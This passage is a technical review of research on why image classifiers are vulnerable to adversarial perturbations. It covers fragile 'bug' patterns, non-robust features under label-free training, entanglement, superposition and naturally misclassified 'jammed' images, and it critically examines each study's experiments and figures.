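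Nakkiran also constructed data with no fragile patterns. Each image is all white or all black, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from $-1$ (black) to 1 (white), and a simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 per pixel. For a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered the prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, so the vulnerability came from fitting the incorrect labels, as in the regression results of Hou and colleagues.

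### How often ordinary attacks exploit bugs

Nakkiran searched for bugs deliberately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a score for estimating how often an ordinary attack uses them. The researchers trained four more networks with the same architecture and training method as the attacked one, and averaged their outputs. If $p$ and $q$ are the averaged class probabilities for an image before and after the attack, and $m$ is the midpoint $(p+q)/2$, the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is

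$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{m_c}}.$$

The score is this distance divided by the same distance averaged over pairs of unaltered images from the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means they hardly react, so the attack probably exploited a bug.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The attack used 100 steps of PGD with a chosen target class. SAM is a training method described below.

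| Budget per pixel | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

With small budgets, many successful attacks on the standard network were bugs. With larger budgets, nearly all successful attacks on it also affected the other networks. Results on SVHN followed the same pattern.

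PGD keeps changing an image after it has fooled the target network, so with a large budget it tends to alter shared features even when this is unnecessary. The proportions in the table therefore depend on how PGD uses its budget, and would be different for an attack that stopped at the first success. The 0.2% at 8/255 does not mean that the network has few bugs, since Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at the same budget without affecting other networks.

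The threshold of 0.10 is also strict. Suppose there are two classes and the other networks are 99% confident on unaltered images. An attack that lowers their confidence in the correct class to 90% scores about 0.19, even though they still classify the image correctly. Some attacks that score above the threshold may therefore succeed mainly because of a bug.

In another experiment that supports the distinction, the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had the training images. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct label on 85.7% of them. Bugs of this kind depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, whereas the patterns that PGD exploits at this budget survive these changes, as real photographs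 do.

Bugs and non-robust features also seem to need different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. SAM reduced the share of bugs at small budgets and raised robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average per-pixel change needed to alter the features the networks shared stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs without making the useful features more robust. The score alone would not prove that SAM removes bugs, because the comparison networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks more alike, attacks will transfer more often and score higher even if the number of bugs stays the same.

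### Learning without labels

An ensemble of similar networks cannot show whether a different kind of learner would find the same features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
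- **Masked image modelling** trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- **Diffusion** trains a network to remove noise from an image.

They built a robust and a non-robust version of each data set with the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained each kind of learner on both. For the label-free methods, they fitted a linear classifier to the learned representation, using the labels of the same altered images, and tested it on ordinary photographs. To compare methods, they divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy after training on the original images.

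On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept 79% of its usual accuracy with the robust images and 31% with the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the reported minimums were 67% and 13%, but the supervised network kept 65% of its accuracy with the non-robust images. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They compare these features to backdoors, meaningless marks that an attacker plants in training images so that a network associates them with a label.

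Non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered photographs, whereas the mark planted in a backdoor attack predicts labels only in images that carry it.

The low scores also have a simpler explanation. In the non-robust set, each image is an ordinary photograph with a perturbation of length at most 0.5, and only the perturbation matches the label. Training without labels does little to make a model represent such a faint perturbation, which adds almost nothing to the error in filling in a hidden patch. Contrastive learning is also designed to ignore small changes in colour and position. The changes in the robust images had no such size limit, so these images could show the labelled class visibly. A model that represents whatever is most prominent would do well on the robust images and badly on the non-robust ones, even if both predicted labels equally well.

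A further experiment addresses part of this objection. Li and colleagues extracted perturbations from the label-free models themselves, starting from random noise, and trained all four kinds of learner on the results. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Source of the perturbations | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
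| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Contrastive learning has non-robust features of its own, since a new contrastive model reached 60.0% from them. The supervised network reached only 18.7%, even though training with labels rewards the use of faint patterns. When the perturbations started from photographs instead of noise, the contrastive model reached 41.8% and the supervised network 22.2%. The training method therefore affects which fragile patterns a network can use, not merely whether it responds to faint ones.

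These results narrow the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but do not refute it. That claim concerns classifiers trained on labels, and Li and colleagues confirm that such classifiers learn from non-robust features. Their results rule out the broader idea that these features are equally useful to every learner.

Attacks also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks shared an architecture. The poor transfer depends partly on details of the attack. When Li and colleagues computed attacks from the contrastive objective, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 59.8% when they left out the random image alterations and extra output layers used in contrastive training, and to 33.2% when they used a simpler objective that only pushes the representation away from its original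 value. An attack on the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The training methods differ, but if a fixed boundary separated them, accuracy would not change this gradually with the attack.

Training details affect a network's robustness even when the data and the objective stay the same, so robustness is not a property of the images alone. Li and colleagues trained supervised networks on robustified images, which were chosen to contain robust features, and tested the networks with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 8.2% without random alterations to the training images and 20.8% with random flips, crops and colour changes.

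### Non-robust parts of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, even though adversarial perturbations look like noise. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, might be fragile on its own but occur wherever the robust shape of a dog occurs. They call this entanglement, and contrast such features with artefacts of a data set that happen to predict the label but are unrelated to the object.

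Researchers tested whether robust and non-robust features are separate by training networks on relabelled images, in which mainly non-robust features predicted the label, and testing them on robustified images, in which mainly robust features do. If the features were separate, the networks should do no better than guessing. Some networks were trained on images relabelled with random targets, and the others on images relabelled by a fixed rearrangement of the classes, as a control for robust feature leakage. In the table, ImageNet-9 is a reduced set with nine classes, and the budgets are those used to adversarially train the networks that supplied the robust features.

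| Test images | Random targets | Rearranged classes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, robustified, budget 0.25 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, robustified, budget 0.5 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary | 49.2% | 38.3% | 11% |
| ImageNet-9, robustified, budget 0.25 | 24.6% | 21.8% | 11% |
| ImageNet-9, robustified, budget 0.5 | 28.6% | 24.4% | 11% |

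The networks trained with rearranged classes give the stronger evidence, because robust features would push their accuracy below chance. Their accuracy was about twice chance on ImageNet-9, but only three or four percentage points above chance on CIFAR-10.

The result depends on how well robustification removes separate non-robust patterns. An adversarially trained network may still respond to some of them, and matching its activations would copy them into the test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that a network trained only on robustified CIFAR-10 images still learned non-robust features, which those images were supposed to exclude. Only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most of them altered features that similarly trained networks shared. The paper attributes this to entanglement, meaning that a robust feature consists of many useful fragile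 parts, which standard training can learn separately. But incomplete removal of non-robust patterns would produce the same measurements.

Springer and colleagues also argue that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. A standard CIFAR-10 network scored 58.3% on images matched to another standard network, but 79.9% on images matched to a network trained adversarially with a budget of only 1/16. The comparison is not quite fair, because matching a standard network takes so little change that the starting image, which usually shows a different class, remains clearly visible.

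Their transfer experiment avoids that problem. Targeted attacks computed on a standard network rarely produced the intended class in networks of other architectures, but attacks computed on a slightly robust network did so far more often. Standard networks therefore seem to use both widely shared features and features more particular to each network. Attacks on a slightly robust network have to use more of the shared features.

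### More features than dimensions

Networks can also become fragile because of how they store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions. This works when few features are present at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that the interference between them adds up.

If a linear layer spreads $M$ directions of length 1 evenly over $d$ dimensions and reads each feature by projecting onto its direction, an attack of fixed length can change any reading by $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as much as it could if the directions didn't overlap. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.2. The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li work in a similar way, since each hidden unit responds slightly to every pattern.

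Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained a small model to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features were rarer, the model stored more of them and became more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number it stored. They could not measure superposition directly in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate activations using a few components at a time. The autoencoders had lower reconstruction errors for more robust networks. This fits their account, but adversarial training could also make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

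Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this result to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of model but made 30 of the 100 features strong (scale 6) to represent robust features and 70 weak (scale 0.2) to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. Standard training kept all 100 at the two levels where features were rarest. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

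The experiment's design almost guarantees this outcome. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input's length, or about 0.9 in the setting where features are rarest, while a weak feature has a value of about 0.19 when present. An attack can therefore erase or create a weak feature several times over, so a model under attack gains little from representing it, even if it has dimensions to spare. The model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting labels, so the weak features are not useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate their distinction between robust and non-robust features. The experiment shows how discarding fragile features can reduce superposition, but it gives no evidence that the non-robust features of photographs are stored in superposition.

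Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. They could recompute the correct class after an attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97).

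How often these attacks transferred between networks depended on correlations in the data. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations covered all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

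Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps with. This complicates the usual test for non-robust features. The vulnerability comes from compression, since a network with enough dimensions is robust on the same data. Yet the attacks can transfer almost perfectly between networks, and the ensemble score would then count them as using features of the data. Transfer shows that networks share a weakness, but a relabelling experiment is needed to show that the perturbations predict the labels of real inputs.

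On photographs, the effect was strong only under heavy compression. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the final classifier. They used the overlaps to predict how each attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Clean accuracy with two dimensions was only 59%. Without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, because the network used fewer of its dimensions. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

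### Errors on unaltered images

If standard networks rely on fragile patterns, those patterns should sometimes indicate the wrong class even in images that have not been attacked. *Natural Jammers* examines images that a standard network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. With a pair of ResNet-50s, this happened on 2,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (4.3%). Only the standard network was right on another 5,002 images (10.0%), so it was still more accurate overall.

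The researchers call the 2,140 images "jammed" because they think fine patterns in the images interfere with correct classification. Filtering out fine detail let the standard network classify 31.8% of them correctly. With the same filter, it still correctly classified 85.1% of the images that both networks had originally got right. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy to 23.7% on the images that only the standard network had got right.

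This is consistent with fine detail helping on some images and misleading on others, but a selection effect could also explain it. The standard network is wrong on every jammed image by construction, so changing its predictions at random could only raise its accuracy there. Many of these images are probably near a decision boundary, where any small change can alter the prediction. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the jammed group and added 873 new ones. Two standard networks with different starting weights would also give different predictions on some images. Applying the filter to those images would show how much of the recovery is related to robustness.

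The choice of model strongly affects which images are jammed. For pairs of networks with different architectures, the images jammed in both were typically less than 15% of those jammed in either. Two random groups of the same size would overlap by about 2%, so some images are more prone to jamming than others.

To test causation, the researchers combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of an image that both networks classified correctly. If the fine detail alone carried the wrong class, the standard network should often give the combined image that class. It did so only 0.17% of the time. Recombining a jammed image's own two parts preserved the error in 99.9% of cases, which mainly confirms that the procedure works, since this recreates the original image. The researchers conclude that fine detail causes the error only in combination with its original coarse content.

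The test does rule out a fine pattern that pushes any image towards the same wrong class. It is weaker evidence for the proposed combination, because 68% of the jammed images were still misclassified after filtering, and the coarse content may have caused many of those errors. Transplanting fine detail from correctly classified images would provide the missing baseline. If the correct class also failed to transfer, the 0.17% would reflect a general limit on how much fine detail from one photograph affects the classification of another, rather than anything specific to jamming. By contrast, networks can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiments across thousands of unrelated photographs, so the patterns behind these natural errors may not be the same non-robust features that attacks exploit.
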